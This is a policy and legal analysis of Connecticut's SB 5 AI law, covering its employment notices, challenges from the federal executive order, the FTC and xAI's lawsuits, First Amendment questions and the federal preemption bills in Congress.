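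Connecticut's version has applied only since 1 October 2026, and the state does not appear to have published a count of the answers. New York requires employers to name the technology, but the Act doesn't, so Connecticut could learn less from a yes.

Legal guides already disagree about how much AI must have contributed to a layoff before an employer has to disclose it. Scace (2026), in *Connecticut Enacts Sweeping AI Law*, tells employers to disclose whether layoffs "are the result of" AI or another technological change, while the National Law Review uses the test of whether technology was a contributing factor. An employer that cut jobs mostly because of falling sales could answer no under the first reading and yes under the second. The Act's phrase, "related to", supports the second. If enough employers choose the narrower reading, Connecticut will end up with blank AI disclosures like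 New York's, even if no employer lies outright.

### How people and firms respond to notices

Even if every employer gives a notice, it can fail if nobody acts on it. The Cornell students had training and a reason to search, yet they often ran out of time after clicking through 17 pages to find a notice and 19 to find an audit. None of the audits they found had enough information for an applicant to decide whether to apply, and only three of the notices mentioned the types of data the tool used. SB 5 should make notices easier to find and more informative, since it requires employers to give them to the person concerned and to list the data.

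Research on other kinds of disclosure gives little reason to expect that applicants will do much with what employers disclose. Wright and colleagues review studies of disclosure, including product warnings and nutrition labels, and conclude that it helps some people in some circumstances and can backfire. One study calculated that reading all the privacy policies a person encounters would take hundreds of hours a year.

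Two of the studies they cite concern job applicants. Leibbrandt and List (2018) ran a field experiment on equal opportunity statements, which employers add to job advertisements to show that they don't discriminate, and found that the statements can reduce applications from minority job seekers. Kang and colleagues (2016) found that such statements can also persuade minority applicants to reveal more about their background, which exposes them to biased decisions. Neither study tested a notice about AI, so we can't use them to predict how a nurse would react to SB 5's, but they show that a well-meant sentence in a job advertisement can change who applies and what applicants reveal, sometimes to their disadvantage.

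An applicant who dislikes what she reads in an SB 5 notice also has few options. The Act gives her no right to ask for a human decision, so she can apply anyway or give up on the job. If eight of a hospital's 400 applicants withdraw, the hospital still has 392 people for ten posts and little reason to change its program. The applicant can't tell whether a human recruiter would treat her better, because employers don't have to publish their recruiters' selection rates.

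There is better evidence of an effect on employers. One company told the researchers that it used automated tools for jobs elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City, to comply with Local Law 144. Wright and colleagues think the law is most likely to work this way, by making employers consider what their tools do and whether they need them. SB 5 could have a similar effect, since a hospital has to find out how its program assesses applicants before it can tell them.

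But that company was avoiding a yearly audit with public results, and having to add a paragraph to an application page is a much weaker reason to give up a tool. Giving it up may not help applicants either, because the company's recruiters may be more biased than the software. No one has measured whether discrimination in the city has gone up or down since the law began.

SB 5's discrimination sections may influence testing more than its notices do. Proskauer argues that employers have an incentive to test their tools and keep records, because a court may consider that evidence. Unlike in New York City, employers don't have to publish the results. That removes a reason to avoid testing, but the public won't learn how many employers have tested.

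### The missing record of risk mandates

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to test hiring software as well as disclose its use, so the city's experience gives critics of SB 5 little support for arguing that Connecticut should have required testing. The law is the closest thing to a private-sector risk mandate for hiring software that has operated for several years. Its results are as much a problem for unions that want audits as for the sponsors of SB 5, because an employer that can decide its tool is exempt can avoid the audit as easily as the notice.

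Colorado's experience can't settle the argument. Nobody enforced its 2024 duties, so no one knows how many employers would have written honest impact assessments or how much discrimination they would have found. Employers would also have had to judge whether their systems were covered and wouldn't have had to publish the assessments, so outsiders might have learned even less than they have in New York City.

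Connecticut's failed SB 435 would have closed much of the gap. The bill covered tools regardless of how much weight their results carried and required employers to file their audits with the state, so an employer with no audit on file could have avoided liability only by showing that it used no such tool. But the law would have been much broader and would have given the labour department a heavy workload.

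SB 5's notices can't provide direct evidence before October 2027. Even then, a count of notices will mean little without knowing how many Connecticut employers use these tools. A survey before the deadline would supply that number, which researchers have never had for New York City, and would help show whether employers dropped or changed their tools once they had to describe them.

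## Whether the president, federal agencies or courts can set SB 5 aside

SB 5's employment notices don't start until October 2027, so opponents still have time to stop them. President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025. His administration has since joined one lawsuit against a state, backed a second, and proposed a theory that federal consumer law overrides some state AI rules. So far none of this has affected SB 5. Companies may be a bigger threat to the Act than the administration, because they can ask a court to strike down parts of it without federal help.

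### What the executive order does

Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), directs federal officials to act against state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national policy. The attorney general must set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge such laws. The secretary of commerce must publish a list of "onerous" ones and make the states on it ineligible for some federal broadband money. The order also calls for two independent agencies to look for ways to override state law and for White House staff to draft a federal statute.

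The order does not mention Connecticut, but SB 5 could meet one of its criteria. The Commerce Department must identify laws that may compel AI developers or deployers to disclose information in a way that violates the First Amendment. A hospital that uses a program to rank applicants is a deployer, and SB 5 will compel it to disclose that use. In *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025), ZwillGen expected the targets to include transparency requirements, bias testing and impact assessments.

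An executive order can't repeal a state law. The Constitution places itself, federal statutes and treaties above state law, but an executive order is an instruction to the president's own officials. It can displace state law only if it draws on power that one of those sources gives the president. President George W. Bush tried to make state courts reconsider the convictions of foreign prisoners by sending a memorandum to his attorney general. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the memorandum did not bind Texas, even though Bush was trying to honour a treaty obligation.

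No statute gives the president general power over state AI laws. These laws therefore stay enforceable unless a court or Congress acts, as ZwillGen pointed out a week after Trump signed the order. On the day of the signing, Connecticut Public carried a report warning that the order might not be legal. The order's instructions are mostly lawful, since a president may tell the Justice Department to sue. It is less clear what agencies can do under those instructions. The order gives agencies no new powers, because they must carry it out "consistent with applicable law".

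### What a year of the order has produced

Most of the agencies missed their deadlines.

| Instruction | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department: set up a task force to challenge state laws | 10 January 2026 | Set up on 9 January |
| Commerce Department: list onerous state laws | 11 March 2026 | Missed; no list by late April, and no sign of one since |
| Commerce Department: tie broadband money to state AI laws | 11 March 2026 | Missed; no notice by late September |
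| Federal Communications Commission (FCC): consider a national disclosure standard for AI models | 90 days after the Commerce list | Waiting for the list |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC): explain when federal law overrides state AI laws | 11 March 2026 | Proposed on 1 July; not final by late November |
| White House staff: recommend a federal statute | None | Published on 20 March |

Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* (2026) explained that the task force had not yet sued anyone, partly because under the order the Commerce Department is expected to first identify which laws to challenge. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) said the agencies had difficult assignments and little time, since their policies would be novel and would have to stand up in court. The Justice Department has since created another AI task force, separate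 from the one that challenges state laws. Dille's *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (2026) describes it as coordinating the department's criminal and civil enforcement involving AI.

The broadband money comes from the $42 billion Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment (BEAD) programme. Up to $21 billion of it may go to purposes other than building networks, such as mapping and helping people get online. The order would deny this part to states with onerous AI laws. According to Roll Call's *Senators press administration for answers on broadband funds* (2026), the Commerce Department has repeatedly missed its own deadlines for explaining how states may spend the $21 billion, so every state is waiting, whether or not it regulates AI. Nearly all the agreements from the first funding round are signed, and the only exceptions named are Illinois and California, so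 Connecticut has probably secured its construction money.

If the department tried to punish Connecticut, the state would have a good case. Congress created BEAD and set its conditions, and courts have been reluctant to let a president add his own. In 2018, for example, a federal appeals court ruled that Trump needed Congress's authorisation to withhold grants from cities that limited their cooperation with immigration officers. CBIA's *White House Moves to Preempt State AI Laws* predicted that attorneys general around the country would challenge any restrictions on funding.

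As of early December 2026, no federal agency appears to have named Connecticut as having an onerous AI law, sued it over SB 5 or denied it money under the order. The state's legislators passed SB 5 less than five months after Trump signed the order, so it does not seem to have discouraged them.

The order's grant conditions have received less notice but could do more damage. Agencies must consider limiting discretionary grants to states that either have no conflicting AI law or sign a binding agreement not to enforce theirs while they receive the money. SB 5 is unusually vulnerable to such an agreement because only the attorney general can enforce its notice rules. If he promised not to enforce them, a hospital could ignore the rules without risk. The same promise would have less effect in Illinois, where an applicant who received no notice can bring her own claim.

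The task force could still challenge the parts of SB 5 that protect children. The order's child safety exception applies only to the statute that White House staff were to propose, not to the task force's lawsuits, although ZwillGen describes child safety as "explicitly carved out from federal preemption efforts". The White House did say it would not target state laws that protect consumers and children, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press story from June.

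Two months later, the Justice Department supported xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in a lawsuit against Minnesota's ban on "nudification", the use of AI to make fake nude images of people. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 20 August that a judge was still considering whether to block the ban. The federal government may therefore oppose a state AI law even if the law is meant to protect people.

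### xAI's lawsuit against Colorado

The administration first went to court in Colorado. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued Attorney General Phil Weiser on 9 April 2026, less than three months before the state's 2024 Act was due to take effect. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* (2026) lists six claims under the First Amendment, the Commerce Clause and the guarantees of due process and equal protection.

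xAI's central argument was that the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination would force developers to give up objective truth-seeking and promote the state's views on subjects such as racial justice. This depends on treating a model's output as speech. xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) accordingly opens by presenting AI systems as "promising instruments of enlightenment and free expression". That description fits a chatbot that answers questions about history better than a program that gives a nurse a score of 61.

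xAI also attacked an exemption in the 2024 Act for discrimination meant to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". In its view, Colorado had banned one kind of discrimination and approved another.

The United States joined the case on 24 April. The Justice Department (2026) described its claim as one about equal protection, although some press accounts, including Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026), also attribute xAI's free-speech argument to the government. The department argued that a company that has to prevent unintended disparities will adjust its system by race and sex until the results look right, so the law ends up requiring the discrimination it is meant to prevent. In its complaint, which the Clearinghouse quotes, the government predicts that "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance".

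This argument has some support, and the best-known example is a Connecticut case. New Haven threw out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done much better than Black ones. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled that the city had broken federal civil rights law, and Justice Antonin Scalia wrote separately that rules on disparate impact might conflict with equal protection.

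But a company can often reduce a disparity by changing a criterion for everyone. And if the government is right that a state can't require companies to prevent unintended disparities, then the federal ban on disparate impact in employment, which courts have applied since 1971, is in doubt too.

### The order of April 2026

Sources disagree about how enforcement stopped. Bloomberg Government reported that a magistrate judge had ordered the pause. Cole's *Trump's DOJ joins xAI suit against Colorado AI law*, published by the Colorado news site *Rocky Mountain Voice*, called it a voluntary freeze rather than a response to a court order.

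Both are partly right. Weiser, xAI and the Justice Department agreed on the pause and asked the court to approve it, which Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung did on 27 April. His order binds Weiser, so he can't resume enforcement whenever he likes. Cole says Chief Judge Daniel Domenico granted the standstill within hours, but the docket shows that Domenico approved only the government's entry into the case that day. Chung approved the pause because it would save the parties money and the court time. He did not assess whether the 2024 Act was constitutional, so his order is not evidence of how strong xAI's claims are.

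The order also bars Weiser from opening an investigation or taking other enforcement action over any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. Such an injunction would temporarily block enforcement of the law while the case continues. If the Denver hospital fails to notify applicants in January 2027 and the court rules in March, Weiser still could not take action against the hospital for the January violation. The protection is not limited to xAI. Colorado's new law, like SB 5's notice rules, leaves enforcement to one official, so an agreement with that official was enough to suspend enforcement of the whole law.

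### What the repeal did to the case

Chung's order covers any replacement passed in the same legislative session, so the pause also applies to the law Colorado adopted in May. But the repeal removed most of what the two complaints challenged. If xAI wants to continue, it will probably have to file a new complaint against the requirements for notices, explanations, data correction and human review.

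xAI must file its request within 28 days of the final adoption of the state's rules. Bloomberg Government gave the passage of a replacement law as another possible trigger, which would have put the deadline in June, but the order mentions only the rules. Weiser adopted them on 19 November. If that counts as final adoption, xAI has until 17 December 2026. If the clock starts only when the rules become final, it has longer. The docket to mid-November showed no request.

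An amended complaint would matter more to Connecticut than xAI's original lawsuit did. The original challenged a law built on risk mandates, which SB 5 does not impose on private employers. An amended complaint would challenge a law based mostly on notices and individual rights, and a ruling on the notices could guide anyone who wanted to challenge those SB 5 requires. The ruling would not bind courts in Connecticut, which is in a different federal circuit.

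The Justice Department might find it harder to join a case against SB 5's notice requirements than it did to join the Colorado case. It entered that case under a provision of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that lets the United States intervene in equal protection cases of general public importance. A company that objected only to writing notices would have no equal protection claim, so the department could not use that provision. It could still support the company with a filing or bring its own lawsuit.

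### The Federal Trade Commission's theory

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. On 1 July 2026, about 16 weeks late, the FTC proposed a policy statement on how that ban applies to AI and to state laws. *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (Moriarty, 2026) notes that the proposal appeared just hours before a holiday weekend.

According to the FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a company may be deceiving users if they reasonably expect its AI system to answer accurately and the company secretly steers the answers towards some other goal. That remains true even if the company is trying to comply with a state law. A state law could therefore require steering that federal law forbids. The FTC (2026) concluded that such a state law is "impliedly preempted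 to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme".

The strongest argument against the proposal is its own concession that a company may be able to avoid deceiving anyone by being truthful about what its model aims to do. A company that can comply with both laws by adding an honest explanation doesn't have to break one to obey the other.

The statement's example, Colorado's "recently revised" Act, is also weak because the revision removed the duties most likely to make a company change a model's output. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) notes that Trump's order had singled out the law before its revision. It is also unclear what accuracy means for hiring software, since who should rank 40th out of 400 applicants depends on the criteria someone chooses. If a hospital stops deducting points for career breaks, it has changed its criteria, but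 the new ranking isn't false.

In its comments, EPIC (2026) urged the FTC to abandon the statement, arguing that the agency had not shown how obeying a state law could be deceptive and that it "lacks authority to preempt state laws". EPIC is almost certainly right that the statement itself cannot preempt state law. An agency can sometimes displace state law by making a binding rule under powers Congress gave it, but a policy statement only announces how the agency reads the law, and a court can disagree.

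The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and its allies also objected on free-speech grounds. EFF (2026) argued that the proposal would make the FTC the judge of which AI outputs are accurate enough, and that the proposal's approach to disclaimers would make this worse. Opponents of SB 5 could use part of that reasoning, because they too would argue that the government can't dictate what a company tells people about its AI.

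As of 29 November, Broadband Breakfast still described the statement as proposed. Even a final version would apply to little in SB 5. The employment notices do not change a tool's output. The chatbot rules change what companion chatbots may write, but refusing to encourage self-harm deceives nobody, and the ban on claiming to be human prevents deception.

The FTC could have some indirect influence because SB 5 relies for most of its enforcement on Connecticut's unfair trade practices law, which directs state courts to take guidance from the FTC's reading of section 5 of the FTC Act. But SB 5 itself makes a breach of its notice rules an unfair or deceptive practice, so a court wouldn't need the FTC's opinion to reach that conclusion.

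### Whether SB 5 conflicts with federal law

A company that wanted to use preemption against SB 5 today would have to find a conflict with an existing federal statute, which is difficult for the employment sections. Federal civil rights law sets minimum protections that states can exceed, and sections 13 and 14 require nothing that it forbids. The federal layoff law also leaves other legal rights in place, and an employer can answer Connecticut's question about AI without violating the federal law.

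The FCC's possible disclosure standard is a more distant risk. It would cover "AI models", which suggests duties for developers such as those in section 2, not a hospital's notice to applicants. Connecticut's attorney general was one of 23 attorneys general who told the FCC in December 2025 that it has no authority to preempt state AI laws, the National Law Review reported.

Section 39, on social media and minors, is the most vulnerable to preemption. Its exception for federal rules on children's data would not stop platforms from invoking section 230, the 1996 federal provision that bars states from treating them as the publisher of what users post. Platforms would argue that limits on recommending posts treat them as publishers. The state would answer that it regulates how platforms deliver posts to children, regardless of what the posts contain.

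### Whether SB 5 burdens interstate commerce

The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between states, and courts infer from this that a state may not favour its own businesses or burden interstate trade too heavily. In his order, Trump objects to "50 different regulatory regimes" and to states regulating beyond their borders.

The Supreme Court made such complaints much harder to win in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in very small pens. Nearly all the pork eaten in California comes from other states, so the law forced farmers elsewhere to rebuild their barns or stop selling there. The producers conceded that the law treated Californian and other farmers alike, but argued that its effects outside California alone made it invalid. The Court rejected that argument. It also rejected their claim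 that the law's costs outweighed its benefits, though the justices disagreed about why.

SB 5's employment notices are easier to defend than the pork law in *Ross*. They cover employers from every state equally, and an Ohio company that hires in Hartford can add a paragraph for applicants there without changing anything in Ohio. Section 15 is closer to the pork law, because the maker of an image generator may find it simplest to attach provenance data to every file it produces anywhere. Under *Ross*, that effect outside Connecticut is not enough by itself to invalidate the law.

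Section 2 is more vulnerable because it restricts the policies and contracts of frontier developers that do business in Connecticut, and many of the employees it protects probably work in California. A developer could argue that Connecticut is regulating an employment relationship that has nothing to do with the state. In *Ross*, the Court distinguished laws that directly regulate transactions outside a state by people with no connection to it. Connecticut would reply that every covered company does business there, and that a catastrophe caused by a model could affect its residents. California already protects the same kinds of employees, so the extra burden is small.

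### Whether SB 5 compels speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to silence it. Courts more readily uphold laws that require businesses to give customers factual information. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), Ohio disciplined a lawyer whose advertisement told clients they would owe no legal fees if they lost, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that a state may require "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about a service if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and isn't unjustified or unduly burdensome.

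*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) shows the limits of that leniency. California required licensed pregnancy centres, many of which opposed abortion, to tell women that the state offered free or low-cost abortions. The Court ruled that *Zauderer* did not apply because the notice was about the state's services rather than the centres' own, and because abortion was a controversial subject. California also required unlicensed centres to disclose in their advertisements that they were unlicensed, in up to 13 languages. The Court found that this notice, though factual, was unduly burdensome and that the need for it was hypothetical.

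SB 5's employment notice is much closer to the lawyer's advertisement. The hospital describes its own program, and the program's name, the data it uses and their sources are facts it can state in a paragraph. The Act doesn't require the hospital to say that the program is risky or unfair. An employer could still object that explaining how a program "assesses" people involves judgement, and that any mention of AI in hiring is controversial.

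A challenge would probably go to the federal courts in Connecticut and then to the Second Circuit, which hears appeals from Connecticut, New York and Vermont. That court has applied the lenient test to disclosures that serve purposes other than preventing deception, such as Vermont's labels on products containing mercury. But in *International Dairy Foods Association v. Amestoy* (1996), it blocked a Vermont rule that made sellers label milk from cows treated with a growth hormone. The state had relied on consumers' curiosity, which the court held was not enough to justify compelling even an accurate statement.

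This could be a problem for SB 5, because the Senate removed the rights that would have let applicants act on the notice. A challenger could argue that the notice now only satisfies applicants' curiosity. Connecticut could reasonably answer that the notice helps applicants realize they may have faced discrimination.

The most relevant recent ruling on AI disclosure comes from California. The state's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish information about their training data, and xAI sued to stop it in late 2025 (Simpson, *xAI v. Bonta*, 2026). According to AI Law Wiki's *xAI v Bonta California AI Transparency Ruling 2026* (2026), Judge Bernal rejected xAI's claims about compelled speech, vague wording and trade secrets. He noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had already complied without apparent difficulty.

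xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which covers California. In a brief supporting the law, the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that courts should apply a relaxed test to laws that promote accurate information about commercial products. The parties were still filing briefs in August 2026. SB 5 would be easier to defend than AB 2013 on trade secrets, because section 11 lets companies withhold them. A loss for California on speech would be more worrying for Connecticut, though it wouldn't bind the Second Circuit.

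The parts of SB 5 that control what a product does raise harder questions. Section 6 bars a chatbot from having romantic conversations with minors and from flattering them to keep them talking. If courts treat a chatbot's output as its maker's speech, these bans restrict speech based on its content, and the state would have to show that it has a very good reason for them and that they are narrow. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat chatbot output as protected speech, but other courts could disagree. The rules on preventing suicide have the strongest justification. The ban on excessive praise would be harder to defend because it is unclear exactly where praise becomes excessive.

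Section 39 faces the most serious challenge. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court indicated that a platform expresses itself when it chooses and arranges posts according to its own standards, but left open whether the same is true of a feed that responds only to users' behaviour. Lower courts have split over state limits on minors' use of social media. Platforms can also compare Connecticut's daily mental health warning to the burdensome notice in *NIFLA*, and they will dispute the science behind the warning.

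The risks in this table are estimates, since no court has ruled on SB 5.

| Part of the Act | Most likely objection | Risk of losing in court |
|---|---|---|
| AI subscriptions (section 1) | Compelled speech about contract terms | Low |
| Frontier developers (section 2) | Regulates employment in other states | Low to moderate |
| AI companions (sections 4–6) | Restricts what chatbots may write | Moderate |
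| Employment notices (sections 7–12) | Compelled speech | Low |
| Employment discrimination (sections 13–14) | Pressure to adjust results by race or sex | Low |
| AI-made media (section 15) | Compelled speech; effects outside Connecticut | Low |
| Layoffs (section 26) | Compelled statement about a disputed cause | Low |
| State agencies' use of AI (sections 37–38) | Few, because the state is regulating itself | Very low |
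| Platforms and minors (section 39) | Restricts feeds; compelled warnings; section 230 | High |

If a court struck down one part of SB 5, the others would probably survive, because Connecticut law presumes that the valid provisions of a statute remain in force.

### Whether a disclosure law is safer in court

The Justice Department's equal protection argument does not apply to SB 5's employment sections. That argument targeted duties to find and prevent disparities, together with an exemption for diversity efforts. Those sections give private employers no such duties and contain no such exemption. SB 5's clause on bias testing doesn't require anyone to test or adjust anything.

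Disclosure requirements also have some political protection. The America First Policy Institute, which supports the administration, wants federal law to distinguish protections such as child safety and transparency from "Colorado-style ideological mandates." SB 5's notices would be acceptable under that distinction, though the order's criterion on compelled disclosure weighs against them.

SB 5's notices are open to a compelled-speech challenge, but risk mandates in their place would have been too. Colorado's 2024 Act required both notices and written assessments of how a system might discriminate. In 2024, the Ninth Circuit kept California from enforcing a rule that made online businesses write reports on how their services might expose children to harmful material, because the rule forced them to give opinions on a contested subject. An employer has less ground to object to naming its software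 than to describing in writing how that software might be biased. SB 5's employment sections therefore face fewer objections than Colorado's 2024 Act did, and nearly all of those objections applied to the 2024 Act too.

The advantage does not extend to all of SB 5. The most vulnerable parts are the rules on feeds and chatbots, which control products instead of requiring information about them. These are also the rules that legislators of both parties most wanted to pass.

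Companies planning to challenge SB 5's rules have reason to file early. In the Minnesota case, xAI asked for an emergency order three days before the nudification ban was due to take effect and nearly three months after it was signed. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) treated the request as an ordinary motion for a preliminary injunction, because such a delay "suggests that harm is not immediate". SB 5's chatbot rules start on 1 January 2027, seven months after Lamont signed them, so a company that asks for an emergency order in the last week of December can expect a similar response.

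## What the bills in Congress would leave of SB 5

Unlike the president, Congress can displace state AI laws. If it passes a valid statute that does so, Connecticut will have to stop enforcing whatever the statute covers. Members have tried to pass one several times since 2025, and the House proposals have become narrower each time. The two House proposals with published text would leave SB 5's employment rules in place and could displace, at most, parts of its sections on frontier developers and AI-made media.

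### From a moratorium to a framework

The first and broadest proposal was in a budget bill that the House passed in May 2025. It would have stopped states from enforcing most laws on AI or "automated decision systems" for ten years. SB 5 did not exist yet, but a ban with that wording would have covered its employment notices almost exactly. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to remove the moratorium, Broadband Breakfast reported.

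Supporters then tried to add the moratorium to the annual defence bill, which attracts unrelated proposals because Congress passes one every year. In a letter of 26 November published by the Office of Congresswoman Doris Matsui (2025), opponents objected to reviving a "sweeping moratorium" that way. Congress left the moratorium out of the final bill in December, the same month that Trump signed his executive order.

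On 20 March 2026, the White House published recommendations for a national standard. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that this framework does not bind Congress but shows what kind of bill the president would probably support. In one of its seven parts, the White House asks Congress to give parents tools to manage children's screen time and privacy settings, and to require "commercially reasonable" age checks on platforms that minors are likely to use. SB 5 has similar rules in sections 6 and 39, so the administration agrees with some of what the Act does, even if it does not agree with a state doing it. The framework's effect on SB 5 would depend on the statute that Congress wrote from it.

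### The Great American AI Act

The first detailed text came in early June 2026 from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Section 121 of *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would stop states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". The ban would end after three years unless Congress renewed it.

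Development means what a developer does to a model before making it available, such as training it and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. States could still regulate what happens after that, including the "distribution, offering, or use" of products that contain a model. Laws of general applicability and common-law remedies would also remain in force.

Suppose a vendor trains a program to rank nurses and sells it to a hospital in Hartford. For three years, Connecticut could not enforce a law on how the vendor must train the model. It could still make the vendor tell the hospital what data the program analyses, because SB 5 requires this disclosure only once someone markets or supplies the tool. The hospital's notice to applicants is even less likely to be preempted, because it concerns the tool's use.

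The draft's effect on image generators is harder to predict. *Frequently Asked Questions* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) lists the duty in California's SB 942 to watermark AI-made images, audio and video among the provisions the draft would preempt. The draft would replace that duty with voluntary federal standards. Section 15 of SB 5 imposes nearly the same duty on the same companies.

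The draft doesn't clearly support that reading. A generator attaches provenance data when someone uses it to make a picture, which happens after deployment. A company could answer that it has to build in this ability before deployment, and some watermarking methods do involve changing the model itself. A court would give the draft's wording more weight than a congresswoman's explanatory sheet, so Connecticut would have the better argument, though it could still lose.

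The draft's layoff provisions would add to SB 5 without displacing it. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of the draft, employers would have to disclose when AI was a "substantial factor" in a mass layoff. They would also have to describe the AI, estimate the percentage of job losses it caused and list any retraining they had offered. Connecticut's question is broader, because it covers layoffs merely "related to" technology, but it requires much less detail. The federal statement would also go to the workers losing their jobs, which section 26 of SB 5 does not require.

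The preemption clause drew opposition from both parties. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). On 16 June, 104 Democratic state legislators, 98 Republicans and one independent asked Congress to remove the clause, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. A safety group complained instead that the plan did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, considered the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework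 but opposed passing it without narrower preemption.

### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a smaller bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925; U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), on 23 July. It would require frontier developers to publish reports on new models and disclose serious incidents. Larger developers would also have to publish safety frameworks and pay for independent audits. The secretary of commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

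The bill's preemption clause, section 9(b), forbids states to adopt or enforce "new substantive obligations" for AI developers in three areas:

- disclosing how they assess and manage catastrophic risks;
- submitting to outside audits or verification concerning those risks;
- reporting safety and security incidents to government.

The section protects state rules for AI deployers and users, laws protecting minors from AI, rules on how states buy and use AI, and generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers. Unlike the June draft's ban, the section has no end date.

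The word "new" could be read two ways. If it means duties that states adopt after the federal act, section 9 would not affect SB 5, which is already law. But the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the bill says the clause targets state laws such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. All three had passed before the sponsors introduced the bill. The sponsors therefore seem to mean any duty beyond the federal ones, whatever its date, and the ban on continuing to "enforce" state laws fits that reading. One more sentence in the bill would settle the question, which a company and a state could otherwise argue about for years.

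### What would happen to each part of SB 5

The table gives the most likely reading of each proposal and the words that reading is based on. The last column covers Trahan's November outline, which would let more protective state laws survive. Since she has not released its text, those entries assume that the rest of section 9 stays the same.

| Part of SB 5 | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act as introduced | Trahan's floor |
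|---|---|---|---|
| AI subscriptions (section 1) | Stands: "offering, or use" | Stands: no link to "catastrophic risks" | Stands |
| Frontier developers: ban on policies that permit retaliation (section 2) | Unclear: "specifically regulating the development" | Stands: not disclosure, an audit or an incident report | Stands |
| Frontier developers: updates to employees who report a danger (section 2) | Unclear: same words | Unclear: disclosure to any "other person" | Unclear: "more protective" |
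| AI companions (sections 4–6) | Stands: "offering, or use" | Stands: "protection of minors"; for adults, no link to "catastrophic risks" | Stands |
| Information from makers of hiring tools (section 8) | Stands: "distribution, offering" | Stands: no link to "catastrophic risks" | Stands |
| Employers' notices (sections 9–11) | Stands: "use" | Stands: "use or deployment" | Stands |
| Employment discrimination (sections 13–14) | Stands: "general applicability" and "use" | Stands: "civil rights" | Stands |
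| AI-made media (section 15) | Unclear: "development" or "offering" | Stands: no link to "catastrophic risks" | Stands |
| Layoffs (section 26) | Stands: not about "development" | Stands: outside the three areas | Stands |
| Verification pilot (section 33) | Stands: voluntary, so not "regulating" developers | Stands: voluntary, so no "obligations" | Stands |
| State agencies' use of AI (sections 37–38) | Stands: "use" | Stands: "procurement or use" | Stands |
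| Platforms and minors (section 39) | Stands: "use" | Stands: "protection of minors" | Stands |

None of the bills would clearly preempt any part of SB 5. The remaining sections set up courses, studies and plans within the state, and none of the bills would affect them. Section 39 would survive under every bill in the table, but it is the part most likely to lose in court, because the First Amendment and section 230 apply even to state laws that the bills preserve.

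Section 2 of SB 5 requires a large developer to tell an employee who reports a catastrophic danger how it has responded. The FRONTIER Act's first area includes a developer's disclosures to "any State, member of the public, or other person" about how it manages such risks. An employee is a person, so a developer could argue that Connecticut may no longer require these updates. Congress presumably had public reports in mind rather than messages to individual employees, but the wording is broad enough to support the argument.

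The ban on policies that permit retaliation should survive the FRONTIER Act, and it would matter more if that bill passed. The June draft had its own whistleblower section, which was stronger than Connecticut's in most respects. It prohibited retaliation itself, not just the policies that permit it. A dismissed researcher could have got her job back with double her lost pay, and gone to federal court if the labour secretary took more than 180 days. The draft also drew on the law that protects federal whistleblowers, which covers reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, so it would probably have protected someone who reported a dangerous model that broke no law.

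The FRONTIER Act contains none of this. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the bill, points out that employers could fire employees for reporting an incident to the Commerce Department through the bill's confidential channel.

### Why the definition of "developer" matters

The FRONTIER Act's duties apply only to companies that train models above 10^26 operations. Broadband Breakfast describes the bill as covering only those companies, but the bill's preemption clause separately defines an "artificial intelligence developer" as any entity that "builds, designs, codes, produces, trains, or owns" an AI model, for itself or for others, unless it is solely a deployer.

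This definition covers most of the companies that SB 5 regulates as makers of hiring tools, chatbots and image generators. It can also cover an employer. If the Hartford hospital pays a contractor to train a ranking model on its past hires and keeps the model, the hospital owns an AI model for internal use and is no longer solely a deployer. The June draft would have a similar effect, because it treats anyone who directs the fine-tuning of an existing model as the developer of the new version.

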